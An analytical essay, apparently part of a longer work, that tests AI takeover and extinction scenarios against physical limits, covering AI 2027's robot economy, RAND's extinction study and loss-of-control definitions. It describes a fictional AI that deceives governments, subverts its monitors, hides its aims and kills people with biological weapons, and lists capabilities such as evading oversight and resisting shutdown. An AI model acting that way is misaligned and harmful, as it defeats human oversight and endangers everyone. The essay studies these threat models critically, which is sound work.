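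Protein design partly resembles designing nanotechnology by thought alone. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in November that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. The proteins were meant to bind to particular targets, and laboratory tests were needed to find out which ones did. About 11% succeeded, according to a Nature news report that UA.News summarised in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

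A success rate of 11% is very useful if one can test many designs at once. With 20 independent designs for the same target, the chance that at least one binds is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. But 11% is far too low for a machine that has to work the first time. If ten parts each had an 11% chance of working, all ten would work about once in four billion attempts. Even if each part had a 90% chance, a machine with 100 essential parts would work about once in 38,000 attempts. Spare parts, tolerant designs and better models would improve those odds. Still, the practical solution is to test each part before combining them, a step Yudkowsky tries to keep short in his scenario.

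Drug trials are slower because they test the drug on sick people. In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

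Insilico has said it took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a candidate drug, which it had by early 2021. Approval in 2029 or 2030 would come about nine years later. If an AI had found the same drug in an afternoon, patients would get it only about a year and a half sooner.

A better drug could save more time than a faster search. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so choosing the right one would avoid years of wasted work. Stronger effects are also easier to detect, so a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. Recruiting them would be quicker, but doctors would still have to follow them long enough to see whether their lungs got worse.

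AI has therefore sped up the search for candidates in all three fields, but checking them still takes anywhere from hours to years. Nanotechnology is closer to protein design than to drug trials, since its early tests would involve molecules rather than patients. Nobody has got far enough to know how many rounds of testing it would need, but a hundred rounds would take an AI just under two years at a week each, or more than 80 years if each round took as long as the Nottingham team's ten months with diamond.

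## AI 2027 and the time it takes to build a robot economy

An AI that can't make nanomachines could still get machines of its own if people build them for it. The AI wins this way in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a story by a team of forecasters that gives dates for events over the next few years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is the former OpenAI researcher who argued with titotal about nanofactories. The team described the factories because, they wrote, much of the project's value would have been lost if they had simply said a superintelligence would find some way to win.

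### Two years of willing construction

In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, has an AI that is better at AI research than any human by September 2027, and China is two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In the other, it races on and soon has a far more capable system, Agent-5, which secretly serves the goals of the AI that designed it. Agent-5 could attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people might still switch it off, so it makes itself useful instead.

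In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments set up special economic zones where they waive regulations and let AI plan everything. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new industrial capacity is used to expand production further.

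In the AI 2027 scenario, special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. AI 2027 estimates that a robot economy of this kind would double in about a year if cut off from the human economy, and faster while the two can trade. In late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, so governments create more around the world. By early 2030 these are full too, as are large parts of the ocean. The AI spends about three months expanding around people and then, in mid-2030, kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

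The authors have revised their dates several times since, mostly those for software milestones. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up its own progress by an amount that the AI 2027 scenario reaches five months later. All of them now expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Neither milestone requires a robot, and although factory building could start early if the software arrives early, the revision gives little indication of how long the factories would take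 to build.

### Thirteen doublings

The story depends heavily on the doubling time. To grow from N₀ robots to N takes

log₂(N / N₀)

doublings, and the total time is that number multiplied by the length of each one. Going from one million robots to ten billion, somewhat more than one per person, is growth by a factor of 10,000. That takes about 13.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time from one million to ten billion robots |
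|---|---|
| 3 years | 40 years |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 6 months | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 5 weeks | 15 months |

Doublings may also get faster as the robots improve. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, all 13.3 doublings take just under five years.

These figures seem hard to reconcile with the story's ending, in which the robot economy has run out of room on land and spread across the sea. An appendix to *AI 2027* puts the growth it depicts at about 1.5 orders of magnitude above today's, which means a doubling every seven or eight months instead of every 20 years. Starting from a million robots a month at the end of 2028, that rate gives about five million a month by mid-2030 and fewer than 60 million robots built in total, or about one for every 140 people. If output doubled every three months, the total would still be under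 300 million.

But the AI could do without people before it filled the sea, once it had enough machines to run its own mines, power stations and chip factories. Sixty million robots working round the clock would put in as many hours as 240 million people with full-time jobs, more than the whole American workforce. If they were as skilled as people, they might well keep an industrial country going. The 2030 date is therefore less absurd than the scenes described around it, provided that the zones can make a million capable robots a month by the end of 2028.

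### Where a doubling time of a year comes from

The appendix's main evidence for a one-year doubling is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which makes about 750,000 cars a year with a total weight of 1.5 million tons. Its guess for the weight of the factory, about 600,000 tons, comes from scaling up the weight of the Empire State Building by floor area. On those figures, the factory produces its own weight in cars in five months.

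This leaves out almost everything the factory depends on. Its steel, batteries and chips come from other plants, which rely on mines and power stations, and all of those would have to double as well. If together these suppliers weigh nine times as much as the car factory, the whole chain takes about four years to produce its own weight. The factory's machines are also harder to make than cars.

Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist and works on pandemic preparedness at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses a better method. He starts from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, so his estimate includes the steelworks and the mines. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, he estimates that an economy with free labour would double roughly once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

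A simple calculation shows why a one-year doubling time is plausible. Suppose an economy's buildings and machines are worth three years of its output. If it put all its output into more buildings and machines, it would double in a little over two years. Free labour would also let factories that now work one shift work three. If every factory could do that, the doubling time would fall to about eight months. In practice it would be longer, because steelworks and chip factories already run day and night, and some output has to replace worn-out machinery. A year falls between these two estimates. However, the calculation assumes that nobody consumes anything, which is unlikely in an economy with human owners.

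Free labour requires robots that can do what workers do. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. This is reasonable as a claim about control, since people already fly drones and perform some surgery remotely. But someone still has to make very large numbers of robots with good enough hands.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the growth into three stages. First AI directs human workers, as it does in *AI 2027*, then robot factories run by themselves, and eventually nanotechnology takes over production. The first stage needs no new robots. They guess that AI could make each manual worker about twice as productive and each organisation about three times as productive, while people leaving office jobs could double the number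 of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise physical output to about ten times today's level.

The threefold gain from better organisation is the largest of those guesses and the hardest to check. One reader objected that the note underestimates the gains, because the best workers may be many times better than average and AI could bring everyone closer to their level. Tenfold growth would be an enormous boom, but it is a little over three doublings, which would leave most of the thirteen still to come.

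Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial explosion to start later than the software explosion and to run more slowly. By their estimates, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. Building a robot that helps build another also takes longer than training a model that helps train the next one. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources would set. *AI 2027* also speculates about artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. These algae are similar to Drexler's artificial plants and raise the same unanswered questions, but the story's dates don't depend on them.

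### Moving the materials

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Shahin Kaveh (2026), a physicist who writes science fiction, uses *AI 2027* as his main example of a scenario that neglects the physical world. Kaveh has always assumed that machines could surpass the best humans. He objects that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to how an AI goes wrong and then "two or three vague paragraphs" to how it kills everyone. He suspects that their writers think of the world as a computer to hack, and so imagine that a superintelligence could copy global supply chains overnight. He argues that hauling enough material across the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being noticed.

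He is right about the length of the final scene, which takes up three paragraphs. But "overnight" is unfair, because AI 2027 allows about two years for construction and includes an appendix on how fast it could happen.

His point about hauling is strongest against the last few months of the story, when the AI is "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". Solar panels weigh about 11 kg per square metre, so covering a million square kilometres, the area of Egypt, would take 11 billion tonnes of them. That is nearly as much as all the cargo the world's ships carry in a year. It is also more than 300 times the area of panels installed worldwide in 2024, so production would have to double eight times to make them within a year. Antarctica alone is 14 times bigger than Egypt. An AI could do all this over decades, and most of the material could come from nearby, but three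 months is far too short at the story's growth rates.

The robots themselves are a much smaller problem. If each weighs 100 kg, a million robots a month would weigh 1.2 million tonnes over a year, less than the cars the Shanghai plant makes in that time. Ten billion robots would weigh a billion tonnes, about half the world's annual steel output.

*AI 2027* forecasts no shortage of raw materials. It says the robot economy would use human mines at first, and that by the time it outgrew them, superintelligences would have found new deposits and invented robots to strip the seabed. It doesn't say how long that would take. People commonly need more than a decade to turn a newly discovered deposit into a working mine. Much of that time goes on permits, finance and deciding whether the ore is worth digging. An AI that was free to act might shorten all of these, but it would still need time to sink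 the shafts and build the processing plant.

George Hotz, a hacker who runs a company that makes driver-assistance devices, attacks a later scenario by the same group on similar grounds. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) lists things that go wrong in making physical objects, such as a supplier sending the wrong part or a component failing after 20 minutes for no obvious reason. It adds that a chip takes three months to make, and that the cheap boat from China takes three weeks however clever the customer is. Hotz also asks "Did you consider the barnacles?" about the group's picture of a data centre in the ocean.

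These delays matter more the faster the economy doubles. Suppose parts ordered today become a working robot in four months. An economy that doubles once a year grows by 26% in that time, so it has to order about a quarter more robots than it would if they arrived at once. An economy that doubles every three months grows to two and a half times its size, so it has to order two and a half times as many. The delays Hotz describes are therefore a nuisance at the speed *AI 2027* assumes for 2028, but a serious obstacle to anything much faster. An AI could shorten some of them by paying for air freight or making parts on site.

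### Does the AI have to hide?

Kaveh's objection about secrecy works well against Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, where strangers mix chemicals for an AI without knowing why. In *AI 2027*, the factories are in the open and investors compete to fund them. The AI's owners want growth, so the AI has no reason to hide its ability to produce it. It does have to hide its intentions, but in the story it has already subverted the systems meant to monitor it. The biological weapons also have to stay secret, but by 2030 robots run the laboratories and nobody can inspect them.

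This makes the scenario harder to dismiss on physical grounds, because at every stage the AI can use the resources of the people it will later betray. McGrew is right that building a bulldozer factory takes bulldozers, but the world already has plenty of them, and in the scenario their owners provide them willingly.

McGrew doesn't think the problem is permanent. His new company, Arda, writes software for factory robots, and InternetUA reports that he eventually expects intelligent machine tools to design and build new factories by themselves. By his figures, that is still far off. A conventional automated line takes half a year to build, to a tolerance of a tenth of a millimetre, and becomes useless when the part changes shape. A factory worker can learn a new job in a day, and a hand-assembly line can adopt a new design in a week. He thinks robot arms are already precise enough for 90%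 of tasks and lack only the software.

This supports the first part of *AI 2027*, in which people wearing headsets do the building. Human hands are more adaptable than any available machine, and they don't need to be manufactured. The AI therefore still needs people until robots can be retrained about as easily.

### A million robots a month

According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output currently doubles about every three years, averaged over all types. Most components are easy enough to get. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into a joint's slow, exact movement. The supply of reducers limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times what factories make now. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but total robot output can't grow much faster than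 its present trend until new factories open.

A million robots a month is 24 times that limit and about 700 times today's output of humanoids. Growing 700-fold requires nine and a half doublings, which would take 28 years at the average rate. To reach a million a month by the end of 2028, production would have to double every two and a half months from December 2026.

The comparison is a little harsh, because AI 2027 mentions "a variety of robots" and doesn't require them to look like people. Factories already make far more small drones than humanoids. But drones can't lay bricks or repair a pump, and a robot economy would need robots that can take over from builders and mechanics. Most of those robots would need many precise joints.

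*AI 2027* uses wartime production to justify growth faster than the present trend. The United States converted car factories to make planes and tanks during the Second World War, and *AI 2027* imagines the same thing happening about five times faster, with a million superintelligences in charge. It describes this as a reasonable but very uncertain guess. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941 and reached a rate of one bomber an hour in 1944. At five times that speed, getting from groundbreaking to that rate would take about seven months.

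Some recent construction has been about that fast. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. The building and the factories that supplied the chips already existed. The local grid couldn't provide enough electricity in time, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. With enough money, people can assemble existing parts very quickly, but they can't get more parts than the world can make.

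Conversion has the same weakness as a model for sustained growth. American factories built about 48,000 aircraft in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944, partly because the country almost completely gave up making civilian cars and moved the machine tools, steel and workers to aircraft. Conversion could give robot production a very fast start, perhaps even a few million a year within two or three years if the shortage of reducers eased, but a country can do it only once. After that, growth would depend on how quickly the whole economy could copy itself. Binder's estimate of one year applies to this later stage and assumes that robots have already replaced the workers.

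### Why people might refuse

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledged in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that sceptics expect two kinds of bottleneck. Some, such as a shortage of computing power, hold back AI itself, while others, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories, hold back its use. If both are severe, AI improves and automates work gradually, taking decades to transform the economy.

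Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a version of the slow view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate steps, and that the last goes only as fast as people and organisations can change. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for one large electric motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years.

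A new factory in a special economic zone avoids much of this delay because it has no old layout to replace and no managers attached to old methods. Fear can also speed up change, as when American carmakers stopped making civilian cars about two months after Pearl Harbor. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for hospitals and insurance companies in peacetime, but much less so for two governments that each believe the other is about to disarm them.

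The story therefore depends on that belief at an awkward moment. In October 2027, only months before the zones open, a whistleblower tells the press that OpenBrain's AI may be out of control. The public is outraged, and Congress issues subpoenas. Voters and officials then have to let a successor of that AI run factories and weapons programmes. Binder would reply that restraint is unstable, because a country that holds back loses ground to one that doesn't. That gives governments a reason to build factories, but a weaker reason to give one AI control of all of them, since a government that fears its rivals also has reason to fear losing command of its own army.

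A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thought that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but do little to show how likely it is. The same is true of much of *AI 2027*. Readers can check its growth rates, and the one-year doubling holds up better than the million robots by the end of 2028 or the crowded oceans of 2030. A later start or slower doublings would move the takeover into the 2030s or 2040s without changing how it works.

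More time would help only if people used it to intervene. In the story, their last plausible chance of keeping control probably comes in December 2027, before the industrial zones exist. Leading members of Congress and military commanders can already consult Agent-5 by then, and within a few months most senior officials come to trust its advice. AI 2027 says that it deliberately leaves out any uncanny power of persuasion, and that its plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to believe, because typical lobbyists win tax breaks and delays to regulations, usually against other lobbyists. Agent-5 gets the American government to let it plan whole industrial zones and to take humans out of some military decisions, while Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing.

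## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

*AI 2027* describes years of factory building, then covers the killing of nearly everyone in three paragraphs. Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied that last step. Their 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines the physical limits an AI would face if it tried to kill every human.

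Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. As Vermeer (2025) explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for *Scientific American*, they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They thought people were "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by looking for such a scenario.

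One sound scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it, because the researchers might have missed something. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A plan with an even chance of killing everyone might not count as a conclusive threat, though most people would call it a serious one.

The team studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, defined as the death of every human being, and set aside whether it would want to. They examined three routes that people already regard as threats to the species: nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate climate change.

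### Nuclear war

For the sake of argument, Vermeer assumes the AI controls every nuclear weapon in the world, more than 12,000 warheads in nine countries. He still expects some people to survive. Humanity is too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter, but even the worst choice of targets would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

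Like the physicists who studied whether the atmosphere could burn, Vermeer starts from the most dangerous assumption. He applies it to who controls the weapons, so his conclusion doesn't depend on passwords or loyal officers. The comparison with the dinosaurs is looser. Nobody knows whether people would survive such an asteroid impact, and *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped us out if they had happened now. A nuclear winter could therefore be milder than the dinosaurs' disaster and still cause human extinction. But people can store food, fish and move, which gives them better odds than large dinosaurs had.

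No physical law fixes the number of nuclear warheads either. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and an AI with its own factories could build more.

Other researchers are less confident that people would survive. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), a study in the medical journal *The Lancet* lists nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century, although it rates the likelihood of both as low.

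### Pathogens and deliberate climate change

Vermeer's team did consider a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer cites research suggesting that a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the planet. To leave fewer than 5,000, the disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

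Even a very lethal disease would not kill people in isolated places who never caught it. The RAND team thought that engineered pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but that an AI would still have to find isolated communities and kill them some other way. The team couldn't tell whether this was a likely route to extinction and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

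The climate route came closer to refuting the hypothesis. Enough of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth too hot to live on, and humanity's large, scattered population would be little help because the heat would reach everyone. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

The word "potential" matters because the report also finds it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". The AI would have to direct chemical production on an enormous scale while hiding its purpose, its actions and their effects. Hiding the effects would be hard, because atmospheric scientists have detected releases far smaller than one that could make the planet uninhabitable. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, were rising when they should have been falling, and within about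 a year they had traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The study therefore dismisses only nuclear war as a route to extinction. It leaves the pathogen route open, and it concludes that climate change could kill everyone but that an AI is unlikely to be able to bring it about. Vermeer's summary, that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause but not completely out of the question, is fair, though it differs considerably from the hypothesis he started with.

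### What an AI would need

According to The Sociable, the report lists four things an AI would need on any of the three routes. It must have the objective of causing extinction, and it must be able to connect to important physical systems such as factories or weapons, keep running without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people so that they help it or fail to notice what it is doing.

The firmest physical limit in the study is that an AI would need to keep running without people to maintain it. Today's AI depends on power stations, networks and data centres that people repair. The RAND team expect that this infrastructure would "almost certainly shut down" if an AI killed those people early in a pandemic. The AI would then stop working while many people were still alive. A robot economy like the one in *AI 2027* would remove this limit only once it could repair itself.

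Robots that people already own might help an AI get started. Another RAND paper warns that millions of them could be "a software update away" from giving a hostile AI a body. But an update can't improve a robot's hardware, so a robot vacuum cleaner still couldn't do work such as replacing an electrical transformer.

The requirement that extinction be an objective is easier to question. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser kills everyone without having that objective, much as people have driven animals to extinction by clearing land for farms. The RAND team conclude that extinction isn't plausible unless someone is trying to cause it, but their conclusion covers only the three routes they studied. It doesn't follow for an AI that already runs most of the world's industry and has no reason to keep the air breathable.

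### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

Extinction means no people are left. If civilisation collapses, most people may die and governments, trade and industry may fail, but the survivors can still recover. In a permanent loss of control, many people may live on, but they can never again decide what happens to them.

A serious reason to study extinction separately comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only extinction prevents all future generations from existing. But a permanent loss of control could also ruin the future, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists human extinction and human disempowerment as separate catastrophes. In their survey of expert opinion,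 Behrens, Alfour and Miotti describe a school of thought whose members expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and then either die out or remain powerless for good.

Vermeer's evidence is mostly about extinction. A plague that left 800,000 survivors would count as a failed attempt in his study, even though it would kill more than eight billion people. The size and spread of the human population make it hard to kill everyone, but they don't protect a power grid or a government.

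The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, made this its main objection a month after the study appeared. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), it points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. At the same ratio, subduing the whole world would take about a million deaths.

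The comparison makes conquest look too easy. German troops had already been fighting on Dutch soil for four days, and they stayed to occupy the country. An AI would need robots, or people willing to obey it, to do the same. But armies from outside freed the Netherlands five years later, and after a global takeover there would be no outside army to do that.

Loss of control also has less demanding requirements than extinction. Scribner reports for Axios that an AI would need to become much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. These requirements overlap with RAND's list, but they don't include the goal of killing everyone or the ability to survive without people. An AI in charge of a working society could still rely on people to maintain it. The 2026 International AI Safety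 Report, which Scribner cites, found that AI systems at the time couldn't cause a loss of control.

RAND takes seriously the possibility of losing control of AI, which could be dangerous even if no one involved were able to exterminate humanity. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to "adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. It calls the risk increasingly plausible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* project, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they first needed to know who or what was behind the attack, because that would shape how they dealt with other countries.

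RAND's experts also disagree among themselves. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes a panel where two of them doubted that AI currently poses an irreversible threat. One of the two, Kalra, stressed how resilient our species has been. Two others, Boudreaux and Alstott, thought that AI does threaten humanity's future, and noted that it could do so without causing extinction.

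Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development, because he doesn't think we should give up its likely benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics and pay for AI safety research. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even without AI. But his study can't show that a shutdown would be a mistake, because it never examined two of the outcomes a shutdown is supposed to prevent.

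### Combined routes, more time and unknown technology

An AI that could use one of these methods could perhaps use several. Suppose three disasters would each leave one person in a thousand alive. If chance alone decided who survived each one, all three together would leave one person in a billion, or about eight people. But the same people would often survive more than one disaster, because a remote village that grows its own food is safer than a city from both war and disease. The combined death toll would probably be lower than this calculation gives, but still higher than from any one disaster.

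The RAND team concede that a capable adversary "might choose to employ multiple methods together", and that each method could then be less thorough. They also accept that a collapse could lead to extinction later, because the survivors would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". A population of 5,000 that grew by 1% a year would take about 700 years to reach five million, and a drought or an epidemic could wipe out the survivors during that time. These concessions weaken the reassurance that a few thousand survivors would be enough, but the study's main conclusions still treat the three routes separately.

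Time would be even more useful to an AI that had already taken control. One reader of the Observatory's post complained that loss of control was a different subject, because RAND had deliberately considered only methods that could kill everyone. The Observatory replied that an AI in control wouldn't need to hurry, since people would probably never get their power back. The reader's point is a fair defence of the study, but it does less to justify using the study as general reassurance about AI. The limits Vermeer describes apply best to an attack on people who can still fight back, hide or repair the damage.

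The Observatory also objects that the study gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three known threats. It has little confidence in people's ability to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than they are. The same reader answered that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete example of a method RAND had missed. The Observatory replied that control over a population would be enough, and pointed to genocides that governments carried out with simple technology.

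Vermeer mentions people who expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but he doesn't try to refute them. He chose threats whose effects his team could estimate. This makes his numbers easier to check than Yudkowsky's, but they don't cover machines nobody has designed. Mirror life falls between the threats his team could estimate and such machines. If it infected crops and wild animals as well as people, living far from a city would offer less protection than it does against a human disease.

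### How the press cites the study

By September 2026 the study had become a standard reference for journalists writing about AI doom. An Associated Press story published by ABC News cites its conclusion that "at present" an AI couldn't cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. The story adds that this could change if governments gave AI a role in the decisions leading to a launch, or if an AI got into the systems without permission.

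Vermeer made a different argument in *Scientific American*. He assumed that the safeguards had failed and still expected survivors. The limits he relied on, such as the distance between people, change slowly, whereas a government can change its command systems in a few years. Readers who know only the safeguards argument might think that extinction would follow if the safeguards failed, while those who know only Vermeer's might forget how many people would die.

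The Associated Press reports that the RAND team expected people, not an AI acting alone, to oversee and carry out a pathogen attack. It also reports that Anthropic had blocked a request for Claude's help with research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Human attackers do not need robots for physical work, so they avoid one of the main obstacles an AI faces. But they would be vulnerable to their own disease and to the collapse it caused, which makes them a more plausible cause of a terrible pandemic than of extinction.

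## The reply that a scenario need not say how

RAND's researchers looked for a way an AI could kill everyone, and the Existential Risk Observatory answered that a superintelligence would find methods they hadn't thought of. Many people who warn about AI answer the charge in the same way. They argue that a warning can be convincing without explaining how the AI would do it, and they don't try to supply the explanation.

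### An illustration or a forecast

One such reply is that the paperclip maximiser is only an illustration. Nobody expects a planet of paperclips, so it makes no sense to ask where the ore would come from.

This reply is right as long as the scenario is used only to show that something is possible. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out a claim of this kind, that almost any goal we could write down would lead to human extinction if something pursued it to the extreme. The paper calls this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It doesn't say whether the claim is true, but it points out that someone who doubts AI is dangerous could accept it, because the claim doesn't imply that anything will ever pursue a goal that far. A "quantitative" version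 would have to specify how far a goal can be pursued before it leads to extinction.

It is a mistake to cite the same story later as evidence that disaster is likely. The paperclip maximiser has factories because the storyteller gave them to it, so we can't learn from the story whether a real machine would get any.

Counting possibilities is a subtler version of the mistake. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the institute's views, argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and compares our situation to a lottery in which most tickets lose. Ben Garfinkel criticised this kind of argument in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020). He said that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If an aeroplane has 100 windows, only one arrangement in about 10³⁰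 has them all closed, yet manufacturers manage it every time. To predict what people will build, we have to look at the process that selects the design.

MIRI does describe a process. It argues that training gives an AI goals that only roughly match what its makers rewarded, much as evolution gave us a taste for sweet food that now leads us to eat junk food. This is a better argument than the lottery argument. Garfinkel answers that training also teaches machines subtle things that nobody can specify, such as how to recognise a face. Neither argument addresses whether the machine could get its factories.

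A detailed story can also mislead when its author is confident only of the general conclusion. In the discussion under *The Problem* on LessWrong, a commenter imagined someone who fears an invasion of the United States but doesn't know which coast it would hit. A larger army might be the right answer in either case, but announcing that the enemy will land in the east would still be wrong, because others couldn't judge what the speaker really expects. The commenter complained that MIRI describes an AI that becomes superhuman very quickly, while its defenders say the conclusion also holds if this takes years. The commenter thought a few years of living with roughly human-level AI would change the situation too much to leave out.

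### Predicting the winner at chess

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a different defence in their online supplement, under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Stockfish 17 is a chess program far stronger than any human. You would have to play at least as well as it does to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. They think the same applies to an AI that is better than we are at steering the real world. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the world "a larger chess board". MIRI adds that real life is worse for the weaker side because it offers many more possible moves.

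The analogy is a good answer to the claim that an AI is dangerous only if someone can describe its exact plan. But we are confident about Stockfish partly because chess programs have beaten people many thousands of times, and nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity. Kaveh objects that the physical world is unlike a chessboard, and he thinks *AI 2027* neglects logistics.

A chess program has the game's fixed rules built in, so it can calculate exactly what position will follow from any series of moves without playing them. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that living things and some other systems are too complex for anyone to understand fully, so even a very intelligent planner must eventually do slow, error-prone experiments. An AI designing a new organism might have to wait a week for an experiment to reveal something as basic as how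 a knight moves in chess.

Rules also limit the stronger player. Nobody, however skilled, can give checkmate on the first move or beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) guesses that the skills that matter have a lot of headroom, but considers this an open question. She expects little in forecasting chaotic systems such as the weather.

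The two sides in chess also start with equal forces. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, estimates what would happen if they didn't. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with an advantage of d points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The post puts the program AlphaZero at about 3,500 points and a grandmaster at about 2,500, so AlphaZero should score 99.7%. It then estimates that taking away AlphaZero's queen would reduce its strength to about 1,500. The grandmaster would now have the advantage of 1,000 points and should score 99.7%.

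This is a calculation, not a match result, and it probably underrates the program. Programs trained to play without a queen do considerably better against people, especially in fast games, where people have little time to avoid traps. Extra material can make up for less skill, but it helps most when the weaker player has time to think.

Another essay on Understanding AI points out that an AI trying to seize power would start without control of any workers, infrastructure or natural resources. Grace adds that intelligence is only one source of power among people. By her rough figures, someone with an IQ of 130 earns between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand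 people several years, even though it had recruited John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the time.

Her examples are most convincing for a single AI somewhat more intelligent than a person. MIRI's minimum is much more capable, equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as we do. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week, though they would still have to wait for test results. The AI in *AI 2027* overcomes its lack of resources because people give it theirs.

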